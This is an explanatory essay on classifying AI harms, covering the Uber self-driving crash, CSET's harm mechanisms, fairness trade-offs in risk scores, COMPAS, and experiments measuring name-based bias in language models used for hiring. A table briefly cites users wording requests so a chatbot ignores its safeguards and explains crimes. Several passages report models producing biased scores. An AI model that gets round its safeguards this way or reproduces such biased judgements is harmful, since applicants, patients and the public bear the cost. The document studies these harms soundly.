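The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges a more basic limit, which is that the scale rates individual incidents and so misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as the loss of jobs to automation. Suppose a scoring program wrongly refuses 10,000 applicants, each with an expected loss of €2,400. Their combined expected loss is €24 million, but no single refusal is likely to make the news, and without news coverage there may be no incident to rate. The OECD definition allows for such harms, because a "series of events" can count as one incident and small incidents can add up to a serious one, but someone still has to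 notice that the events form a series.

### Whether "intangible" marks a difference in kind

Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible and intangible harm because people agree more about tangible harm, which makes the data more consistent. They don't claim that tangible harm matters more. But they define tangible harm as material, and therefore observable and verifiable, which suggests that the harms themselves also differ.

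These properties don't always go together. A bank balance is no more material than a credit score, but a fall in it counts as tangible because anyone with the records can check it. People can often check for discrimination too. An auditor who finds that a model treats a second nationality as a risk factor has verified differential treatment. Hoffmann and Frase call bias, misinformation and rights violations intangible, but they think annotators can assess them with enough certainty. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* list 43 incidents of differential treatment by race and 21 by sex.

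Conversely, it can be very hard to prove that a system caused a tangible harm. The family and the hospital agree that the patient with the missed tumour is dead, but they disagree about what would have happened otherwise and which alternative is relevant. On the counterfactual account, every harm depends on a comparison with something that never happened, so nobody can fully observe a harm. People don't notice this with a broken arm because everyone agrees that the arm would otherwise have been fine.

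Distress also differs from a fracture mainly in being harder to prove. The child who saw the violent video is either still upset or not, but other people can find out only indirectly. Diagnoses and questionnaires provide some evidence, and better ones would provide more. Calling psychological harm and much discrimination "intangible" therefore mostly means that they are difficult to prove with the evidence available.

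In the football camera case, by contrast, everyone knows what the camera did, and the fans could describe exactly how they felt. The annotators would still disagree, because they differ on whether a spoiled broadcast is bad enough to count as harm. Similarly, people could know every fact about the model and the Dutch family whose higher risk score nobody acted on, and still disagree about whether a higher score based on nationality is a setback when it has no further effect.

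This disagreement is about which interests people have, and better measurement won't resolve it. People can disagree in the same way about tangible harm, such as whether a scraped knee is worth recording. CSET counts even scraped skin as tangible harm, but an organisation that adopts its framework can decide otherwise. A report of intangible harm would be more useful if it stated whether the facts are in doubt or only their importance, because an audit can help only with the facts.

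## Accident, misuse and harm from systems that work as designed

A warehouse robot might break a worker's arm because a sensor failed, because a hacker interfered with its software, because a colleague drove it into him, or because the company had set it to move too fast for people to avoid. The injury is equally tangible in each case, but different people are to blame and different measures would have prevented it. Researchers therefore also sort harms by cause.

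An accident is unintended harm that results from how people designed, built or operated a system. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. In an attack, someone interferes with the system itself so that it stops behaving as its operator wants. A system can also cause harm while working as its designers intended. These categories overlap because some describe people's intentions and others describe how the system is functioning. It is clearer to ask separately whether anyone intended the harm and whether the system malfunctioned.

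| | The system malfunctions | The system works as designed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intends the harm | Accident with a fault: a sensor fails and the robot hits the worker | Accident without a fault: the robot moves at the speed the company chose |
| Someone intends the harm | Attack: a hacker alters the robot's software | Misuse: a colleague drives the robot into the worker |

"Malfunction" can mean either that a system departs from its specification or that it does its job badly. The Uber crash of March 2018 was a malfunction only in the second sense.

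### What the Uber car detected, and when

The woman who died in Tempe was Elaine Herzberg (Fortune, 2019). She was 49 and was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The fullest public account of her death is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents.

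The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected her.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
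| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and moving along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer round her; held back braking for one second |
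| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The sensors worked, but the software used their data poorly. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving across the road. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, as vehicles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have allowed for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crossing might be trying to cross.

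Uber's engineers had also limited how the car could brake. If avoiding a collision required slowing by more than 7 metres per second every second, the software did nothing for one second, so that it could check for a false alarm or the human operator could take over. At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was doing about 19.3 metres per second and was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg. The distance it needed to stop at the permitted limit was

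*v*² / 2*a* = 19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

Because the car couldn't stop in time without exceeding its braking limit, the software didn't brake hard. It still didn't when the second was over, because the engineers hadn't designed it to do so just to make a crash less severe. The car hit her at 39 mph. By the same calculation, braking at the limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed to below 20 mph, if the brakes could have reached full force instantly.

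The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real results might have been worse.

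That left the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She was looking down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to react.

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software discarded old positions, waited a second and did not brake, all as engineers had specified. The crash therefore belongs in the right-hand column of the table above under the first meaning of "malfunction", but in the left-hand column if the standard is what a self-driving car is for.

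### One crash with causes at several levels

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It then listed contributing factors that reached well beyond her:

- Uber had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. About five months before the crash it had stopped requiring a second person in the car.
- Arizona didn't require companies to apply for permission to test, so no official had examined Uber's precautions.
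- Herzberg crossed where she had no right of way, and a high level of methamphetamine in her blood had probably impaired her judgement.

Uber knew about some of these risks. In the ten months up to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, even though its managers seldom checked the recordings. It also used motorised dummies on a closed course to teach operators to expect people to cross the road outside marked crossings, which its software did not allow for.

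The crash was an accident in the sense that nobody intended Herzberg to die, but the operator, the engineers, the managers and the state could still be seriously at fault. The NTSB uses the word in much the same way, publishing "accident reports" that don't assign blame. American law bars anyone from using these reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages.

The levels also affect one another. Research on automation shows that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so a more reliable system can make its supervisor less attentive. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and faults Uber for not planning for it. It is close to what Ferrario and colleagues call simple trust, which starts when someone stops checking. The operator had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her inattention was her own fault, but it was also a predictable result of asking one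 person to watch a machine that usually needed no intervention.

### Six mechanisms in CSET's incident study

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for CSET, Hoffmann (2025) reviewed more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and found six recurring ways in which harm comes about. She divided them by whether the harm was intended.

| Mechanism | Who or what goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
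| *Intentional* | | |
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system in order to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user does harm that the developer didn't want | Users of the forum 4chan faked celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings |
| Attack | An attacker changes how the system behaves | Users word requests so that a chatbot ignores its safeguards and explains how to commit crimes |
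| *Unintentional* | | |
| AI failure | The system makes errors or gives biased output | A program in Arkansas miscalculated home-care hours for over 19 per cent of the disabled people in its scheme |
| Failure of human oversight | People don't catch the system's mistakes | Britain cancelled thousands of visas after voice-recognition software flagged 97 per cent of recordings of an English test as suspicious |
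| Integration harm | A working system has bad effects where people deploy it | Scheduling software at Starbucks gave staff constantly changing shifts at short notice |

Misuse here covers only cases in which the developer didn't share the user's aim, which is narrower than the definition at the start of this section. The distinction matters for prevention because a government can ban an app whose only purpose is harmful, but it can't sensibly ban every voice generator that someone might abuse.

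Integration harm is the easiest of the six to overlook, because testing the software would not reveal it. Chicago's police, for example, installed sensors that detect gunfire. Over the next six years, police sent officers to about 70 sensor alerts a day, and the number of dispatches doubled. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911, and were less likely to arrest anyone. The longer waits harmed people who may never have heard of the system, regardless of how well it recognised gunshots.

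Hoffmann checked the six categories by applying them to a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failure played a part in 89, more than any other mechanism. Another 48 were either misuse or harm by design, but outsiders couldn't tell which because they didn't know what model was behind the harm. An incident can involve several mechanisms at once. The Uber crash would be an example, since the software failed to recognise a pedestrian and its supervisor failed to notice.

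Most of the sampled incidents were classified as unintentional, partly because the study classified incidents that way unless there was evidence otherwise. Hoffmann says that intention is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard between unforeseeable mishaps and deliberate injury. The database also depends on journalists, who are more likely to write about celebrity deepfakes than about shift schedules, so integration harm is probably underrepresented in the sample.

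### The MIT Risk Repository's causal scheme

CSET studied harms that had happened. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected the risks that other people have warned about. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks, and classifies them by three causal factors:

- **Entity:** whether a decision or action by a human or by an AI system causes the harm
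- **Intent:** whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal
- **Timing:** whether it occurs before or after the system goes into use

Each factor also has a category for risks that do not fit the others. The frameworks attribute 42 per cent of the risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to people. They present 35 per cent as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional, and leave the intent behind the rest unclear. About 62 per cent of the risks arise after deployment. Only 13 per cent arise before it, when the labelling work that Raji and Dobbe describe takes place.

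These percentages measure how often authors mention a kind of risk, not how often it happens or how bad it is. So they don't conflict with CSET's finding that most incidents are unintentional.

The two studies also mean different things by "intentional". For Slattery and colleagues, a harm is intentional if it is an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal. If Starbucks' managers had known that the new software would disrupt employees' lives and had bought it anyway to save money, the disruption would be an intentional harm in the MIT scheme. Hoffmann classifies the real case as unintentional because the company is unlikely to have bought the software *in order to* cause hardship. The doctrine of double effect relies on the same distinction between foreseeing an effect and aiming at it. Anyone who compares figures from the two sources needs to allow for this difference in definitions.

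The entity factor is hard to apply when people and software both contribute to a harm. In the Uber crash the software misclassified Herzberg, but engineers had decided what it should do with an uncertain classification, and a human was supposed to be watching. The scheme would put such a case under "other", along with cases where the cause is unclear. That category holds 21 per cent of the classified risks. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from people and AI systems interacting, and that they haven't yet tested whether independent users would classify the same risk in the same way.

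### Structural causes

Both schemes look for a person or system that caused the harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that this can miss the most important part of the explanation. When the essay appeared, most writers divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. People worried about misuse ask how to change a malicious person's motives or keep the technology away from him, while people worried about accidents ask how to make an engineer more careful or competent. Both groups assume that the risk would fall considerably if one person behaved differently.

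A technology can contribute to harm without malfunctioning or being misused when competition or the wider situation pushes everyone towards the same risky choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Their example is Europe's railways before the First World War. On one disputed account, interlocking timetables forced countries to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a war even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence if it became so good at tracking submarines and missiles that governments feared losing their weapons in a first strike. They would then be under pressure to act early in a crisis, and a war could follow without any AI system taking part in it.

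Structure can also influence how people build AI, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the Uber crash as an example. Relying on early press reports, they say that engineers disabled emergency braking because a jerky car would compare badly with competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing the unit. The NTSB's report, published nine months later, gives more technical reasons, namely false alarms and radar interference. The two explanations are compatible, since false alarms make a car jerky. The NTSB's report also contains some evidence of commercial pressure. Uber told investigators that having one operator in each car instead of two allowed it to put more cars on the road.

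A more attentive operator would probably have prevented this crash, so it isn't structural in the strict sense, which requires that changing one person's behaviour would have made no difference. The structural explanation is stronger over thousands of drives, because replacing individuals did less than changing the job would have done. Uber had already dismissed nine operators for using their phones and retrained nine others, and it still had an operator watching television.

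### Where discrimination belongs

"Accident" describes how a harm came about and "discrimination" describes what kind of harm it is, so the two don't belong on a single scale. Slattery and colleagues therefore use a second classification, by subject, in which discrimination and privacy are separate headings. This allows any kind of harm to be paired with any kind of cause, and discrimination does arise in very different ways.

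Bias can be an error, as when LinkedIn's search tool apparently once favoured men's profiles over women's. Hoffmann classes this as an AI failure. Nobody is known to have wanted that result, and it made the tool worse at finding suitable people.

Harm can also be part of a system's design. The Dutch tax authority's fraud model was working as built when it raised the scores of families with a second nationality, whatever its makers intended. The intent is clearer with apps that make fake nude images, which are often used to humiliate their victims, overwhelmingly women and girls.

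People can use a system to discriminate even if its designers did not intend it. TikTok's moderation software sometimes removes a video automatically once enough people have reported it, even if the video breaks no rule. Right-wing trolls exploited this by mass-reporting videos from members of minority groups. The software worked as designed each time, and the effect was to censor people because of who they were.

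Finally, discrimination can be structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention segregation as an outcome that can arise without anyone wanting it. AI could contribute to such outcomes. Suppose ten banks use AI to score loan applicants on local repayment records, and people in one district, mostly from an ethnic minority, repay less often because employers have long refused to hire them. All ten systems predict repayment accurately, so the banks refuse most applicants from the district. Businesses there close for lack of credit, more people lose their jobs, and the next year's repayment records are worse. If one bank started lending there, it would probably lose money and the district would still be short of credit.

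A company that expects discrimination to be an error will look for a fault in its software. It might find one in a search tool, but not in TikTok's rule or the ten accurate credit scores. The remedy for TikTok's rule is to stop removing videos based on reports alone, and the remedy for the credit scores is to change lending policy across the whole market. Whether the scores are unfair depends partly on which measure of fairness one accepts.

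### For and against the word "accident"

The best reason to keep the word is that it comes with methods that engineers have tested in aviation and other industries. One is redundancy, which means adding safeguards so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. If an operator misses one hazard in ten, a second operator misses one in ten, and an automatic brake fails one time in ten, then all three fail together in

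0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one case in a thousand. Uber had removed or weakened several such layers. When it resumed testing in December 2018 it put the second operator back, left Volvo's emergency braking on, installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away, and limited the cars to 25 mph. It could do all this without first settling who was to blame.

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, which limits how well the method transfers to discrimination and other unfair decisions. In the British visa case, two staff members had to agree before declaring a test invalid. They still declared more than half of the recordings flagged by the software invalid. Hoffmann thinks this was probably because people tend to defer to a machine's verdict. If both reviewers defer to the software, the second adds almost nothing. A reviewer who hadn't seen the software's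 verdict would have been a better safeguard.

Accident investigation is also broader than Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest when they complain that thinking in terms of accidents directs attention to the last step before the harm. The NTSB began with the operator, then examined the company's management and Arizona's lack of oversight. It recommended that federal regulators require safety assessments from companies that test on public roads, which would change the structure in which companies compete.

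However, in ordinary speech "accident" suggests bad luck. A company that describes a death as a tragic accident is usually asking for sympathy, and the word leaves out the fact that the company had caught 18 people using their phones. People can call something an accident and still blame someone for it, as they do with Boeing and the two 737 MAX crashes. But a reader who sees the word in a press release may not know that an accident can be someone's fault. Anyone who uses the word can prevent this misunderstanding by saying what the people responsible knew and what they could have done.

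"Accident" also suggests a sudden event, which suits a collision better than a shift rota. Starbucks' employees had no single bad moment that an investigator could reconstruct. The word becomes misleading when a company learns that its system is doing harm and leaves it running, even if nobody intends the harm. The first month of unworkable shifts might reasonably count as an accident, but if the shifts continue after the staff complain, the company has decided to let them bear the harm.

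## Bias and discrimination

"Biased" can mean faulty or unjust, and a system can be either without being the other. People call LinkedIn's search tool biased in the first sense because it favoured men's profiles by mistake. They may also call accurate credit scores biased in the second sense because a poor district gets no loans.

### Bias, unfairness and discrimination

In statistics, bias is error that is consistently in one direction. A delivery app that predicts every parcel will arrive ten minutes earlier than it does is biased, but it treats all customers alike. Calling a system unfair is a moral judgement about how it treats people, and it requires a standard of what they are owed.

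Discrimination is narrower than unfairness. Sangiuliano's *Discrimination*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins by defining discrimination generically as disadvantaging someone because of a trait she has. The trait is usually one such as race, sex, religion or disability. An employer who hires only his relatives is unfair to everyone else, but it would be odd to call this discrimination.

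A prediction can be free of statistical bias and still lead to discrimination. Sangiuliano describes a restaurant owner who would lose racist customers if he hired staff of a certain race. A program that forecast his revenue correctly would recommend against hiring applicants of that race, and he would discriminate by following the recommendation.

Lawyers, especially in the United States, distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, as the Dutch tax authority's model did when it counted a second nationality as a sign of fraud. Disparate impact comes from a rule that doesn't mention the characteristic but disadvantages one group disproportionately. For example, a program that rejects every applicant without a high-school diploma has a disparate impact on Black applicants wherever a smaller share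 of Black people than white people have finished high school. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes the 80 per cent rule, a rough test that American regulators use for employment. If women have the highest job-offer rate, at 25 per cent, then at least 20 per cent of men should get offers.

Researchers also distinguish harms of allocation, in which a system withholds something valuable from a group, from harms of representation, in which it portrays a group in a distorted or degrading way. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) mentions examples of both. Online advertising systems showed advertisements for highly paid jobs to women less often than to men, which is a harm of allocation. Searches for distinctively Black names were more likely to bring up advertisements for arrest records, which is a harm of representation.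 This harm of representation can lead to a harm of allocation if an employer searches for an applicant's name and sees such an advertisement.

### How bias gets into a system

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides bias into three categories according to its source:

- **Systemic bias** comes from institutions and society, and from data that record their practices, such as the repayment records of the district where employers refused to hire people.
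- **Computational and statistical bias** comes from systematic errors in data and algorithms, often because a sample doesn't represent the population.
- **Human-cognitive bias** comes from how people interpret a system's output or fill in missing information. The British visa staff who deferred to voice-recognition software are an example.

All three can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. NIST adds that reducing them doesn't guarantee fairness, since a system whose predictions are balanced across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

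Skewed samples cause trouble because training usually reduces the average error, to which a small group contributes little. Suppose 95 per cent of the photographs used to build and test a face-recognition model show light-skinned people. If the model gets 2 per cent of those wrong and 20 per cent of the others, its overall error rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%

A developer who looked only at this figure might be satisfied. Real facial recognition systems have performed worse on women and Black people. Kusner and Loftus think that when software struggles with Black faces, a likely cause is training data made up largely of white people.

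A model can also use stand-ins for a protected characteristic. Developers often delete race or sex from the data, an approach that Kusner and Loftus call "fairness through unawareness", but an address can reveal a person's race fairly accurately. Training gives weight to any input that reduces the error, so if race correlates with the outcome in past records, and postcodes correlate with race, the model will give some weight to postcodes. Deleting every such input may leave too little information to make a prediction. Deleting race from the records altogether also makes discrimination harder to detect, because an auditor needs to know people's race to compare outcomes.

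### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

The third common cause is a poorly chosen target. A model predicts whatever its developers record as the right answer, which may differ from what they want to know.

American hospitals use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used score using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, and white patients had 3.8.

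The algorithm didn't use race. Its developers trained it to predict the following year's medical costs, as a measure of need, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poorer access to transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients.

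To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black; the share would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores.

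The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target from cost to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Cost was a poor measure of who was ill, although there were reasons to use it, since the programme was partly meant to save money and insurers record costs carefully.

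### Why two measures of fairness conflict

Even when the target is right, two reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a bank scores 1,000 loan applicants from each of two districts. If they all got loans, 500 from District A and 300 from District B would default. These proportions, 50 and 30 per cent, are the districts' base rates. The bank scores each applicant as either "high risk", meaning a 70 per cent chance of default, or "low risk", meaning a 20 per cent chance. It refuses everyone at high risk.

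| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk applicants | 600 | 200 |
| Of these, would default | 420 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| Low-risk applicants | 400 | 800 |
| Of these, would default | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| False positive rate: would repay, but refused | 180 of 500 (36%) | 60 of 700 (8.6%) |
| False negative rate: would default, but approved | 80 of 500 (16%) | 160 of 300 (53%) |

The score is well calibrated in both districts, which means that the stated risks match what happens. A "high risk" rating means a 70 per cent risk wherever the applicant lives. But an applicant who would repay is more than four times as likely to be refused in District A as in District B. The bank also approves only 40 per cent of applicants in District A, half the rate in District B, so it would fail the 80 per cent rule if that rule covered loans.

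The bank can't remove the difference by building the score more carefully. Let *p* be a district's base rate and PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of high-risk applicants who would default. The defaulters whom the bank refuses make up *p*(1 − FNR) of all applicants, where FNR is the false negative rate. The repayers whom it refuses make up (1 − *p*)FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Dividing the second quantity by the first must give (1 − PPV)/PPV, and rearranging this produces a formula that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses:

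FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the bank improved its score until it missed only 16 per cent of defaulters in District B, as it does in District A, with PPV still at 70 per cent. The false positive rate in District B would then be 15.4 per cent, still far below District A's 36 per cent. If PPV and FNR are the same in both districts but *p* differs, the false positive rates must also differ unless the high-risk label is never wrong.

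Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores with any number of levels. Instead of error rates, they compare the average scores of people with the same outcome. Let *x* be the average score of repayers and *y* the average score of defaulters. In a calibrated score, the average over everyone in a district equals its base rate:

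(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, and so *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

Two districts with different base rates can share the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. Prediction is then perfect, with every defaulter scoring 1 and every repayer scoring 0. The only other exception is when the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and his colleagues also prove that even approximately satisfying the conditions requires coming close to one of these two exceptions.

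The bank could equalise the error rates by approving about a third of its high-risk applicants in District A at random and refusing a sixth of its low-risk applicants in District B. Both districts would then have a false positive rate of 24 per cent and a false negative rate of 44 per cent. But refused applicants would have a 70 per cent chance of default in District A and a 50 per cent chance in District B, and the number of approved borrowers who default would rise from 240 to about 356. The bank would also refuse 133 people in District B who were no riskier than those it accepted.

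### The COMPAS dispute

American courts have used COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe, to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who did, Black defendants were about half as likely to have a low-risk score. Northpointe replied that a high score was equally predictive for both groups, and other researchers found that COMPAS was well calibrated.

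Chouldechova examined the same data and found that both sides were right about the figures. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51 per cent for Black and 39 per cent for white defendants. By her formula, if predictive values and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, these base rates would make the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The false negative rate was lower for Black defendants, which widens the gap.

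The difference matters when a high score brings a harsher penalty. If a high score added a year to a sentence and the two groups had the error rates of the two districts, people who would never reoffend would serve 3.3 months longer on average in one group than in the other. This would be a disparate impact even if nobody intended it.

But the theorem doesn't justify COMPAS. Some imbalance is unavoidable if a high score is to mean the same thing for both groups, but its size also depends on the tool's accuracy. The theorem also doesn't establish that the base rates reflect how people behave. Those rates come from arrest records, and if police watch one group more closely, its recorded rate will be too high. ProPublica and Northpointe both measured the tool against those records, so neither could detect a skew in them.

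The result also applies to human judges if they estimate risks for groups with different base rates, so replacing software with people doesn't avoid the conflict.

The theorem also doesn't determine which measure to prefer, and Kleinberg and his colleagues explicitly make no recommendation. The choice depends partly on what a high score leads to. When it leads to prison, a false positive deprives someone of their freedom, so there is a strong case for considering false positive rates. In the hospital programme, a high score brought extra care, so the worse mistake was to miss someone who was ill.

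### What makes discrimination wrong

None of these measures explains why discrimination is wrong. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that it is wrong because it makes people worse off. This view easily covers unintended discrimination, since a sick Black patient who misses out on extra care is worse off whatever the algorithm's developers intended.

Deborah Hellman thinks discrimination is wrong when it demeans people by treating them as having lower moral worth. Whether an act demeans people depends on its meaning in its social setting, so the discriminator need not intend an insult. A law that made people of one race sit at the back of the bus would demean them even if the seats there were just as comfortable.

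Cook (2020), in *The Importance of a Pluralist Account of Discrimination*, writes that Sophia Moreau asks in her book *Faces of Inequality*, "why is inequality wrongful?" For Moreau, discrimination can be wrong because it keeps a group in an inferior social position, because it denies people the freedom to make choices without having to weigh how others see their race or sex, or because it denies them goods they need to participate as equals.

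The Dutch family whose second nationality raised its fraud score, but whose payments nobody stopped, is a good test of these views. On the harm account, the unused score seems not to have wronged the family. A defender of that account could answer that the tax authority put the family at risk, and that this is itself a disadvantage. Sangiuliano mentions a similar reply about discriminatory beliefs that nobody acts on. But the appeal to risk fails if the score could never have had any effect, for instance because the authority had already cancelled its fraud checks.

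On Hellman's account, the score can be wrong even without any such risk. A state that treats foreign nationality as a sign of dishonesty arguably ranks some of its citizens below others, whether or not it stops their payments. The argument is weaker for the hospital's algorithm, which disadvantaged Black patients by relying on a cost figure. The algorithm's makers apparently hadn't noticed the figure's effect, and it is hard to say what demeaning message its use expressed.

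Moreau's concern for freedom doesn't seem to apply to a family that never learned of its score, because the score can't have influenced the family's choices. Her concern about social position might apply, because if the state routinely regards people with two nationalities as suspects, they have a lower standing even in years when no official contacts them. On that view, the wrong is the authority's whole practice, and one unused score is only a small part of it.

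Slavny and Parr (2016), in *Harmless Discrimination*, argue that the harm account misses some wrongful discrimination. In *Revisiting Harmless Discrimination*, Parr gives the example of Marta, a Hispanic lawyer. The hiring committee at one firm doesn't want Hispanic colleagues, so its members use their contacts to get her a better-paid job at the firm she likes most. Marta is better off, and she is grateful because she doesn't know why they did it. Parr thinks the committee members have still wronged her.

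Richard Arneson replies that bad intentions alone don't make an act wrong. Someone who angrily sticks pins in a Justin Bieber doll may be foolish, but he does Bieber no wrong. Parr accepts this, and adds that bad intentions can make a discriminatory act wrong only if the act has some probability of affecting its target, though the effect needn't be harmful. This condition excludes the doll case, because the pins can't affect Bieber, but it covers the committee's decision, which affected Marta.

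By Parr's test, an official who added nationality to the fraud model out of dislike for immigrants wronged even the families whose payments continued, because the score might have affected them. If a training program selected nationality and no official had a bad motive, Parr's argument gives no reason to think those families were wronged, though Hellman's and Moreau's accounts still might.

Marta's case persuasively suggests that discrimination can wrong someone without harming her. If so, a requirement to avoid harm doesn't cover all discrimination. Even if disrespect counts as a harm, which would make the committee's act harmful, the disrespect would explain why the act was wrong, and a developer who checked only for injuries, losses and distress would still overlook it.

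### Bias in language models used for hiring

Researchers usually look for bias in language models by submitting the same application under different names, a method economists have long used to test employers. Courts are also hearing claims of bias in AI screening software. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells such software to employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

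In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, which reports that ruling, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone screening. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in having a typically Black or a typically white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose white names 2.12 percentage points more often, somewhat more than the 1.6 points an earlier experiment found among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The evidence for a reversal over time comes from a single older model, but the later results count against the assumption that language models always favour white men.

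In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They had five models estimate a salary for each version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior one. The average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for men in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role. The effects of race were less consistent.

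The male and female versions of the résumés also used different adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate in three of four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior recruiter. So some of the original gap came from the adjectives. An employer who checked only interview invitations could miss a bias in pay.

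The surrounding text also affects bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added company descriptions and instructions such as to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent between groups, even with instructions to avoid bias. According to Keita and colleagues, the gaps favoured Black and female candidates. When Karvonen and Marks neutralised the patterns of internal activity that represent race and gender, the gaps fell below 2.5 per cent in every test.

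*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested how the wording of job advertisements changed the scores that six downloadable models gave to candidates. Assertive, stereotypically masculine wording lowered female candidates' scores, with an effect size of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that the two sets of scores don't overlap. Wording that hinted at excluding outsiders lowered non-white candidates' scores, with effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.76. The main cause was a label stating the candidate's group. Real applications often lack such a label, so these effects may not carry over to ordinary résumés.

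### A test that found almost no bias

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates, with only the names changed. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the models' shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. Being first on a list moved a candidate up by 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to any effect of race or gender on the rankings.

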